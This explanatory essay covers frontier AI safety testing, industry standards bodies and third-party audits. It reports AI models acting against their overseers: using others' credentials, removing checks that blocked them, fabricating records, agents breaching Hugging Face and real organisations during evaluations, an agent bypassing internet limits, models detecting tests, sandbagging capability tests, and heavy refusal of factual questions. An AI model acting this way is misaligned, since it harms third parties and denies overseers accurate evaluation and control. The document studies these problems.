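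Even thorough elicitation only covers the tools and prompting methods that exist on the day of the test. Customers may later connect the model to new tools, or someone may find a better way to prompt it. Karnofsky told Wiblin that it was hard to define when a system had improved enough to need another test, because improvement can come from better tools, longer inputs, new instructions or more training. A company can partly protect itself by setting its threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, which leaves some margin for later improvements but causes more false alarms.

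### Good behaviour that may not last

Behaviour tests may be less informative about AI systems than crash tests are about cars, a comparison Karnofsky made in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. A test crash gives a fairly good indication of what would happen in a real crash. If a problem gets through anyway, the usual result is a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky wished AI safety worked like this, and gave four reasons why it might not.

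He named one of them after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his use of performance-enhancing drugs. Suppose researchers retrain a model that sometimes deceives them, and afterwards see less deception. The model may have become more honest, but they would see the same result if it had become better at deceiving or had learned to deceive only when nobody would find out.

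An AI system may behave well only while people can modify it or shut it down, and researchers have no clean way to test what it would do if people couldn't. This is called the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who judges his daughters by how they treat him while he rules and learns what they are like only after giving up his throne.

Karnofsky's other two reasons concern differences in ability. Weak models cannot yet do the things that researchers worry about, so studying them may be like studying human medicine with only laboratory mice. Methods that work for AI about as capable as humans may also fail for far more capable systems, a problem he compared to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

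The laboratory-mouse problem has eased since he wrote. OpenAI has used AI agents with a large computing budget to search its models for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up records without telling the user. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly. The King Lear problem has not eased, because no laboratory can give a model real power over people to see what it does.

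Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there was now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. But Mallen also said that researchers can learn little from test results about how a model behaves outside the specific settings they tested.

### Models that recognise a test

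A test is informative only if the model would behave similarly outside it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses what happens when a model realises it is being tested. Infobae reports OpenAI's view that this can lead a company to overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave in real use. Each generation of models is also better at detecting tests. Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools or obstacles that seem designed to provoke them, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor.

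Chinese models have the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months they went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

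In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) used a test at OpenAI of whether models heed warnings they meet during a task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real coding work. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, although one would expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. Depending on the model, written reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones.

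A likely explanation is that the models often misjudged the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and stating the wrong one lowered it substantially.

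This complicates the rule that a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. The rule holds for capability tests, because a model is very unlikely to break into a network by misunderstanding the exercise, but in a behaviour test a misunderstanding can produce a false alarm. The study covers only six models from one company and matches test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap may differ in other tests.

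Another experiment suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. With an added sentence in the instructions saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The post calls its findings very tentative, and they come from a single task. They do not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since the added sentence also hinted at what the test measured.

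Models can distort capability tests as well. A model that recognises a test of dangerous ability might underperform, either deliberately or because it has misread what the testers want, and its low score would look like a lack of skill. Testers can search its written reasoning for signs of this, but that method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI researchers found that one model's reasoning about how it might be graded had become so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

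Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that developers were losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. OpenAI has responded by combining fixed tests with searches by auditing agents and monitoring of actual use, including use by its own staff. Monitoring real work avoids artificial settings, but a company learns about a failure only after it has happened.

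### How quickly tests wear out

A test stops being informative once every new model gets the same result. A well-known example is METR's time-horizon suite, a collection of tasks, mostly in software, for which METR knows roughly how long a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that were unreliable with its current tasks.

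Longer tasks would help for a while. Estimates from spring 2026 put the horizon's doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a suite that reached eight times further, to 128 hours, would last three doublings, or one more year. A 128-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working weeks, so every new task would be expensive to write and time.

Zero Energy, which took AISI five months to build, stopped being useful even sooner. Models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. If models learn to solve tests faster than testers can build new ones, companies will make some of their decisions without a working test.

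A test that no longer distinguishes the best models can still be useful for weaker ones. A start-up whose model is a year behind the frontier could learn something from running The Last Ones, AISI's earlier range. A company at the frontier whose model has solved the hardest available test has to rely on its safeguards instead.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going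 back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). AISI also had an incident in its own testing.

Testing then stopped in several places. Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Stopping was prudent, but a company that suspends its evaluations also stops learning what its models can do. A test therefore has to be safe enough to run in order to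 provide any information.

The need for many runs makes the problem worse. If each run of a hacking test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting a real organisation, the chance of at least one such accident is 26 per cent over the 300 runs needed to bring the upper bound down to 1 per cent. Testers also have to choose their containment before they know the result, so a test of whether a model can break out of a secure network needs containment that would hold even if it can.

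Cutting off the internet is the obvious precaution, and AISI did so for Zero Energy, according to Mathur. But if a model expects an internet connection, its absence is one more clue that the model is in a test. Better containment can therefore make behaviour tests less realistic, though this matters less for capability tests.

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models itself and hopes to place its staff inside AI companies, so it would benefit from the change it recommends. But its point about timing holds regardless, because a test cannot prevent harm that happens before it is run.

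### Standards now or better science first

With so many open problems, it is unclear whether companies should adopt any standard yet. A poor test delays safe models and may certify dangerous ones, and companies may be slow to replace it once they have organised their work around it. The argument against waiting, which Karnofsky made for rough thresholds, is that companies keep building stronger models in the meantime.

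Karnofsky still took the dilemma seriously, and compared AI with two older fields. American nuclear power regulators quantify the risk from a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators measure a drug's effect on health indicators chosen in advance. The possible harms of AI are broader and vaguer, and he thought a mature understanding of them could easily take decades. Because the wait might be so long, he found it unattractive to delay either AI development or regulation until the science matures, though some people favor one or the other.

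He suggested that companies treat their tests and thresholds like their products, releasing an early version and improving it with experience. Critics would then do better to ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, than to complain that the first version lacks rigour. He thought this approach suited voluntary policies better than laws, because a government has to win a new political battle to revise a law. However, a company that is free to improve its thresholds can also loosen them, so frequent revision alone doesn't show that its policy is getting better.

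Part of the dispute comes down to the base rate. Suppose each failing model costs its company $10 million in delay, during which the company adds protections that remove any danger. Each dangerous model that passes has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. A lenient standard uses the single test from the earlier example, and a strict one requires a model to pass two such tests. For 1,000 models, the total expected costs are:

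| Dangerous among all models | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | $3.3 billion | $2.2 billion |

The strict standard leads to a smaller total loss once about 3 per cent of models are dangerous. Two people who agree about every error rate and the loss from each error can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how common dangerous models are. The totals also combine losses that fall on different people. The company bears the whole loss from a false alarm, while most of the damage from a missed danger falls on others, so a company that counts only its own losses will prefer the lenient standard in both cases.

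AISI favours acting early. It wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026 that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Inc. Russia reports that AISI planned to publish drafts of voluntary industry standards within weeks, on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk. Developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable. AISI also conceded that it did not know when or how much AI progress would speed up.

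Some parts of a standard can be set without knowing how common dangerous models are. A company can report how many runs it made, how long its testers had, which tools and extra training they used, and how often the model seemed to recognise the test. Reporting this is a small burden even if dangerous models turn out to be rare, and it would let outsiders distinguish a result of zero in ten runs from zero in three hundred.

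## How companies could come to share one set of tests

The proposal's second premise is that companies can share their tests, so that no company can pick only the ones its own models pass. Sharing a test can mean sharing a list of dangers to look for, the tasks testers give a model, the threshold at which a score counts as a warning, or the response to a failed test.

Companies can agree on which risk to test for and how to test for it, but still disagree on what result counts as a failure or what to do about one. Suppose companies A and B run the same laboratory trial for biological weapons risk, and each finds that its model raises novices' success rate from 5 to 18 per cent. If A's threshold is 15 per cent and B's is 25, A's model fails and B's passes, though both are equally helpful to an attacker. If both companies used 15 per cent, both models would fail, but A might delay its release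 for three months while B only blocked certain questions. An engineer choosing between the two would therefore learn little from hearing that both "test for biological risk".

### What company policies have in common

METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies agree most about which dangers to list. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological weapons in some form, ten cover hacking, and six cover automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion. The list from the Canadian company Cohere differs most from the others and includes malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code.

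The companies have less in common in the tasks they use to test models. Seven say they will try to bring out a model's full ability during testing, and nine say when or how often they will test. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Anthropic's biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined trials of how much the model helped novices, attempts to automate acquiring a pathogen, and the public benchmark LAB-Bench. Any company can run LAB-Bench, but it would need Anthropic's materials and methods to repeat the other tests.

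Nine companies set capability thresholds. Three of them defined their lower biological threshold as follows in the versions that METR compared in December 2025:

| Company and level | Who receives the help | What the help must achieve | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | None in the definition |
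| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic technical background in the field | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The table shows how far apart the companies were at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the table may not match the companies' current wording.

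Whether a model passes a test can depend on the baseline. Suppose 5 per cent of novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, 15 per cent with AI systems already on sale, and 18 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 13 percentage points to the 2021 rate but only 3 to the rate with existing AI. If the warning level is 10 points, the model fails when compared with 2021 tools but passes when compared with existing AI. If the baseline is always the AI already on sale, five new models in a row could each add 3 points and raise the success rate from 15 to 30 per cent without any of them failing.

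The names of the levels can be misleading because companies define them differently. Microsoft's Critical level includes a model that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI reserves Critical for more extreme abilities, such as helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, so OpenAI might rate the same model only High.

The companies also differ in how they respond to a warning. All twelve describe protections for released models, and eleven describe measures against the theft of a model's files. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only six do both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere does neither.

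METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, all of which had capability thresholds. By December 2025 nine more companies had published policies, and three of the twelve (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) had no such thresholds. Publishing a policy has therefore spread faster than agreement about what it should contain.

### Separate policies or a common author

Karnofsky suggested in 2023 that each company first outline its own tests. Companies can then learn from one another's drafts, and a mistake in one policy does not automatically spread to the rest.

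It is less clear whether the policies will then converge. A company benefits from copying the format of its competitors' policies, because outsiders expect such a document. But it has little commercial reason to copy a threshold stricter than its own, unless employees or investors understand the difference and care about it.

Governments could write a common set of tests, but the legal rules that METR cites let companies choose their own thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Two companies could follow both and still set very different thresholds.

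Outside evaluators have made more progress with shared tasks. AISI and METR each give models from several companies the same tasks, so anyone can compare the results without any company having to adopt a competitor's tests. But an evaluator cannot make a company treat a certain score as a warning on its own authority.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own behaviour and safeguard tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could test them properly.

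Anthropic reported that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than it liked. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions.

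Because of those refusals, testers who share tasks would also need to agree on a scoring rule. One model might answer 30 of 100 questions and get 20 right and 10 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. Given these same answers, a tester who counts errors would prefer the first model, and a tester who counts correct answers would prefer the second.

OpenAI cautioned that the exercise was not an exact comparison, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. It was also done only once, on models that were already public, and the companies had no common thresholds or agreed response to a bad result. Still, a company that designs its tests around its own models may not notice what the tests leave out, and a competitor has the skill and the incentive to find those gaps.

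The Frontier Model Forum is a more permanent form of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as biological safety tests and thresholds. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps companies build a common list of dangers and learn from one another's tests, but each member still sets its own thresholds and decides how to respond.

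### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, proposed a body with more authority. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described an American "Standards Body" that would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model above certain scores as frontier. Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States.

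According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, the body would develop the tests and run those relevant to national security with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. It would assess hacking, biological and other threats, and how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found a major risk.

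The full 30 days would give evaluators about 21 working days, just over the 20 in AEF-1 and far more than the four SecureBio had for GPT-6 Astra. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could share its model a week before release and still comply.

Hassabis wanted the body to regularly update the benchmarks that decide which models need a review, but this could exempt models that would have needed one earlier. Suppose the body reviews models that score above 50 in 2027 and raises the threshold to 70 in 2028. A start-up's model that scores 60 in 2028 would not be reviewed, even though it is no less dangerous than it would have been in 2027. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities and using the moving one only to decide which models need the most intensive tests.

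The proposal was popular within the industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised it, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, also welcomed it in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. He particularly liked the reference to independent technical experts, because he did not think government and large technology companies should make these decisions alone.

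Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something stricter than Hassabis's plan, which was based on a financial regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would create a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

### The comparison with FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It also monitors trading for manipulation and licenses people who sell securities. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that FINRA's members pay for it through fees and that it operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

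FINRA can be strict with the firms that fund it because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. It can fine a member, suspend it or expel it, and expulsion effectively ends the firm's business with the public. Hassabis's proposal would eventually have given the AI body similar power through access to the American market. The plan that the companies later developed, as the press reported it in September, lacks that power so far:

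| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Companies' plan in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Who takes part | Most brokers who deal with the public, by law | Volunteers at first, later every frontier developer in the US market | Undecided |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |

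The two industries also differ in what a regulator can check. FINRA can compare a firm's trades with written rules, such as a ban on trading ahead of a customer's order. An AI standards body would have to judge whether a score on an imperfect test shows a dangerous ability, and experts disagree about that. Copying FINRA's structure would not settle those disagreements, but it could make one body responsible for choosing a working answer and revising it.

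### From the essay to the Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held several working-group meetings about a standards body after July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Altman said he would welcome a federal framework, but the leading companies had to set up a safety standards body even without government support.

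Hassabis had wanted federal oversight, and the companies tried to get it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the White House drafted an executive order, but that it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang opposed it in public. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

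On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. They planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

According to 李, the plan is for SAFA to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The reporting rules could become useful before anyone agrees on a threshold, because a company that learns how a competitor's agents escaped a test can check its own systems for the same weakness.

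The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or only set standards for others. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to its work. If SAFA only sets standards, it can stay small, but it depends on other organisations having the staff, computing power and access to apply them. If it tests models itself, it needs much more money, most of which would probably come from the companies whose models it tests.

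Candidates for its leadership included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a possible scientific adviser. So was Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His board seat shows how hard it is to find people who understand frontier models and have no tie to a company that makes them. According to 李, the group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

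The first round of reviews would not include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download. SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. ITPro questions why foreign companies would submit to an American body, and notes that the only incentive Hassabis offered was access to the US market. SAFA can't grant or deny that access without a law behind it.

SAFA still appears to be a plan in early December 2026. At least one web page from October describes it as already launched, but neither The Information nor the other major news reports support that. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, reviews what the companies had done since mid-September but mentions no working standards body. The companies have not necessarily given up, because their target launch date has not passed. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's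 AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind. On 4 December he was still backing efforts to establish common principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

In November ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, but Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did sign the voluntary White House Accord, whose signatories promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to both groups, which could help to align the standards, but neither group includes all the companies that would need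 to use them.

### Rules that favour their authors

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to the Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, similarly criticized Amodei's later proposals for mandatory audits and assessments. Ya Libnan reports that he called them "regulatory capture", arguing that only large companies could absorb the fixed costs.

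Exempting less capable models would reduce the cost to small companies, but it would not settle who writes the tests. Suppose companies that run their models on their own servers write a standard requiring every developer to be able to cut off a user who misuses its model. Those companies can comply, but the developer of an open model cannot, because users run their own copies. The rule would protect the public from a real danger and also protect the companies that wrote it from competition, so knowing who benefits is not enough to judge it.

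A better check is whether the rule follows from a published threat model and whether a different protection would reduce the risk as much. Open-model developers would need enough votes in that process to affect the outcome. Cohere's signature on the November declaration suggests that some critics accept common standards when they can help write them, but they might not accept the thresholds SAFA chooses.

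### One test, one blind spot

If every company relies on the same test, they all miss whatever it misses. Suppose five companies build models with the same hidden danger, and any one test has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If each company uses its own test and the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all five miss the danger is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If they share one test, the chance is 20 per cent.

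On average, one company misses the danger in both cases, since five times 20 per cent is one. Separate tests therefore help mainly if a company that finds the danger tells the others. If it keeps quiet, its competitors may release dangerous models anyway. This is a reason to have rules on sharing information about incidents and test results, even among companies that otherwise disagree.

A shared test may also be better than the separate ones it replaces, because more people fund it and check it for mistakes. Companies can keep both advantages by adopting a common core and adding their own tests. However, the shared and additional tests would have some of the same errors, because the companies hire from the same small field and read the same research.

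### Training for the test

Companies can prepare their models for a test they know in advance. A comment published with Marcus's essay compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. The comment adds that secret tests that keep changing are harder to cheat, but that a company that fails one may suspect the testers treated it unfairly.

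A dishonest company could cheat on a capability test, where a high score is a warning, by teaching its model to do badly on the known tasks while keeping its other abilities. It could cheat on a behaviour test by training the model to behave well in the situations that testers use. Even an honest company could do this by accident if the tasks ended up in its training data.

Testers can publish the threat model, the scoring rule and some sample tasks, and keep the other tasks secret while they are in use. They can compare a model's scores on public and secret tasks of equal difficulty. If a model completes 10 per cent of the public tasks and 50 per cent of the secret ones, someone has probably trained it to do badly on the public tasks. When the testers retire the secret tasks, they can publish them so that a company that failed the test can check whether the tasks were fair.

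This works less well when a model recognises tests in general. Such a model may behave well on secret tasks too, and then there would be no gap between the two scores to expose it.

### Competition law

Competition law prohibits many agreements between rivals because they can raise prices or keep out newcomers. Companies may still write standards together, which often benefits customers, but a safety purpose does not exempt them from the law. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the US Supreme Court that its members could refuse to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, because competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument. In 1988 it held that makers of steel conduit were not immune from competition law when they packed a standards meeting with new voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code.

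The legal risk depends on what the AI companies share. A common list of dangers or set of test tasks leaves each company free to decide when to release its model. A common threshold limits that freedom somewhat. An agreement to delay releases or slow development after a failed test limits it much more. Such an agreement would do the most to prevent harm, but it is also the most open to legal challenge, because customers get fewer new products and the companies compete less.

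Amodei has asked for a waiver from competition law so that companies can coordinate, and the companies already face a competition lawsuit. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, may not be sympathetic. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has publicly described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central's commentary *Incumbent Advantage*.

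SAFA may also have lost some legal protection when it lost government oversight. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A private AI body with no public supervisor could not make that argument. Without a waiver, its safest course would be to publish tests and recommended thresholds and let each company decide separately whether to hold back a model that fails.

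## Who runs the tests and checks the results

If each company decides for itself whether to hold back a model that fails, employees and investors can react only when they learn of the failure. Suppose twenty companies test their models and four fail. Two admit it and lose recruits and funding. The other two announce a pass. An engineer looking for a job sees eighteen passes and cannot tell which two are false. All the pressure falls on the two companies that admitted failing, and the next company with a bad result has a reason to hide it.

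A company can also mislead people by leaving things out. Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

### Testing the model and verifying the claims

A company that tests its own model knows it best but has the most to lose from a bad result. A third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the company, can run its own tests on the model and verify the company's claims about its tests and protections.

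In the earlier example of a research assistant for laboratories, specialists hired by the company spent 500 hours trying to get past its protections and found no reliable way. An outsider testing the model would make fresh attempts and might find a weakness that the records don't show because the specialists never looked for it. An outsider verifying the claim would read the records of those 500 hours to check whether the specialists had the version that customers use and whether anyone left out a successful attempt. Fresh tests would not reveal such an omission.

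METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with access to non-public material. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that this model and Anthropic's less capable ones posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to establish much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

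METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. If METR had only tested the model, it would have agreed with Anthropic and missed the faults in the argument. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report in response.

### Three levels of access

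How much an evaluator can conclude depends on what the company lets it see and do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions and reading the answers and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off and with a version that does not refuse | Outline of training topics, list of protections, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
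| AL2 | Additional training on the evaluator's own data, and the probability of each piece of output | Detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal activity, and freedom to change how it is trained | Full internal test reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Suppose a model solves 10 of an evaluator's 100 problems about failed virology experiments. At AL1, the evaluator can use the version of the model that does not refuse, so it can rule out refusals as the cause of the low score. But the evaluator cannot tell how well the model would do if a thief trained it further.

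At AL2, the evaluator can do that training itself, on a few hundred solved problems. If the score rises to 45, the dangerous ability was easy to bring out. If it stays near 10, a thief would probably need much more effort to bring it out, though the model may still be underperforming on purpose. At AL3, the evaluator can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's internal activity and check its result against the company's full records. Finding no signs would make deliberate underperformance less likely but would not rule it out.

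AL2 also helps evaluators work out how likely a rare answer is. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a dangerous answer is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of one half, given the tokens before it. The model will produce that answer with probability 0.5^10, or about once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read outputs has about a 75 per cent chance of never seeing it in 300 attempts. With AL2, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability by multiplying the token probabilities. However, the calculation covers only one exact wording, and the model might give the same help in many others.

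Companies worry that giving evaluators deeper access will leak their secrets. Token probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design, and an evaluator that works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can keep the model on their own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, and use confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. They consider AL2 clearly feasible. The feasibility of AL3 is less well tested because, as far as they could find, no outside evaluator had yet tried that depth of access on a company's closed model.

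Many evaluations have been shorter than even AL1 requires. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of the minimum. Deeper access does not fully make up for the lack of time, because additional training and new tests take time.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with complete access to one model may never learn that the company's staff use a more capable one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including how they use AI internally, secure their information and make safety decisions. In an audit as they define it, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant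 standards.

Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What the auditor can vouch for | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, relying less on its own statements | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
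| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems and processes, taking less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

A company determined to cheat could therefore still fool an auditor working at the levels feasible now. Such audits would mainly catch honest mistakes, wishful thinking and careless lies.

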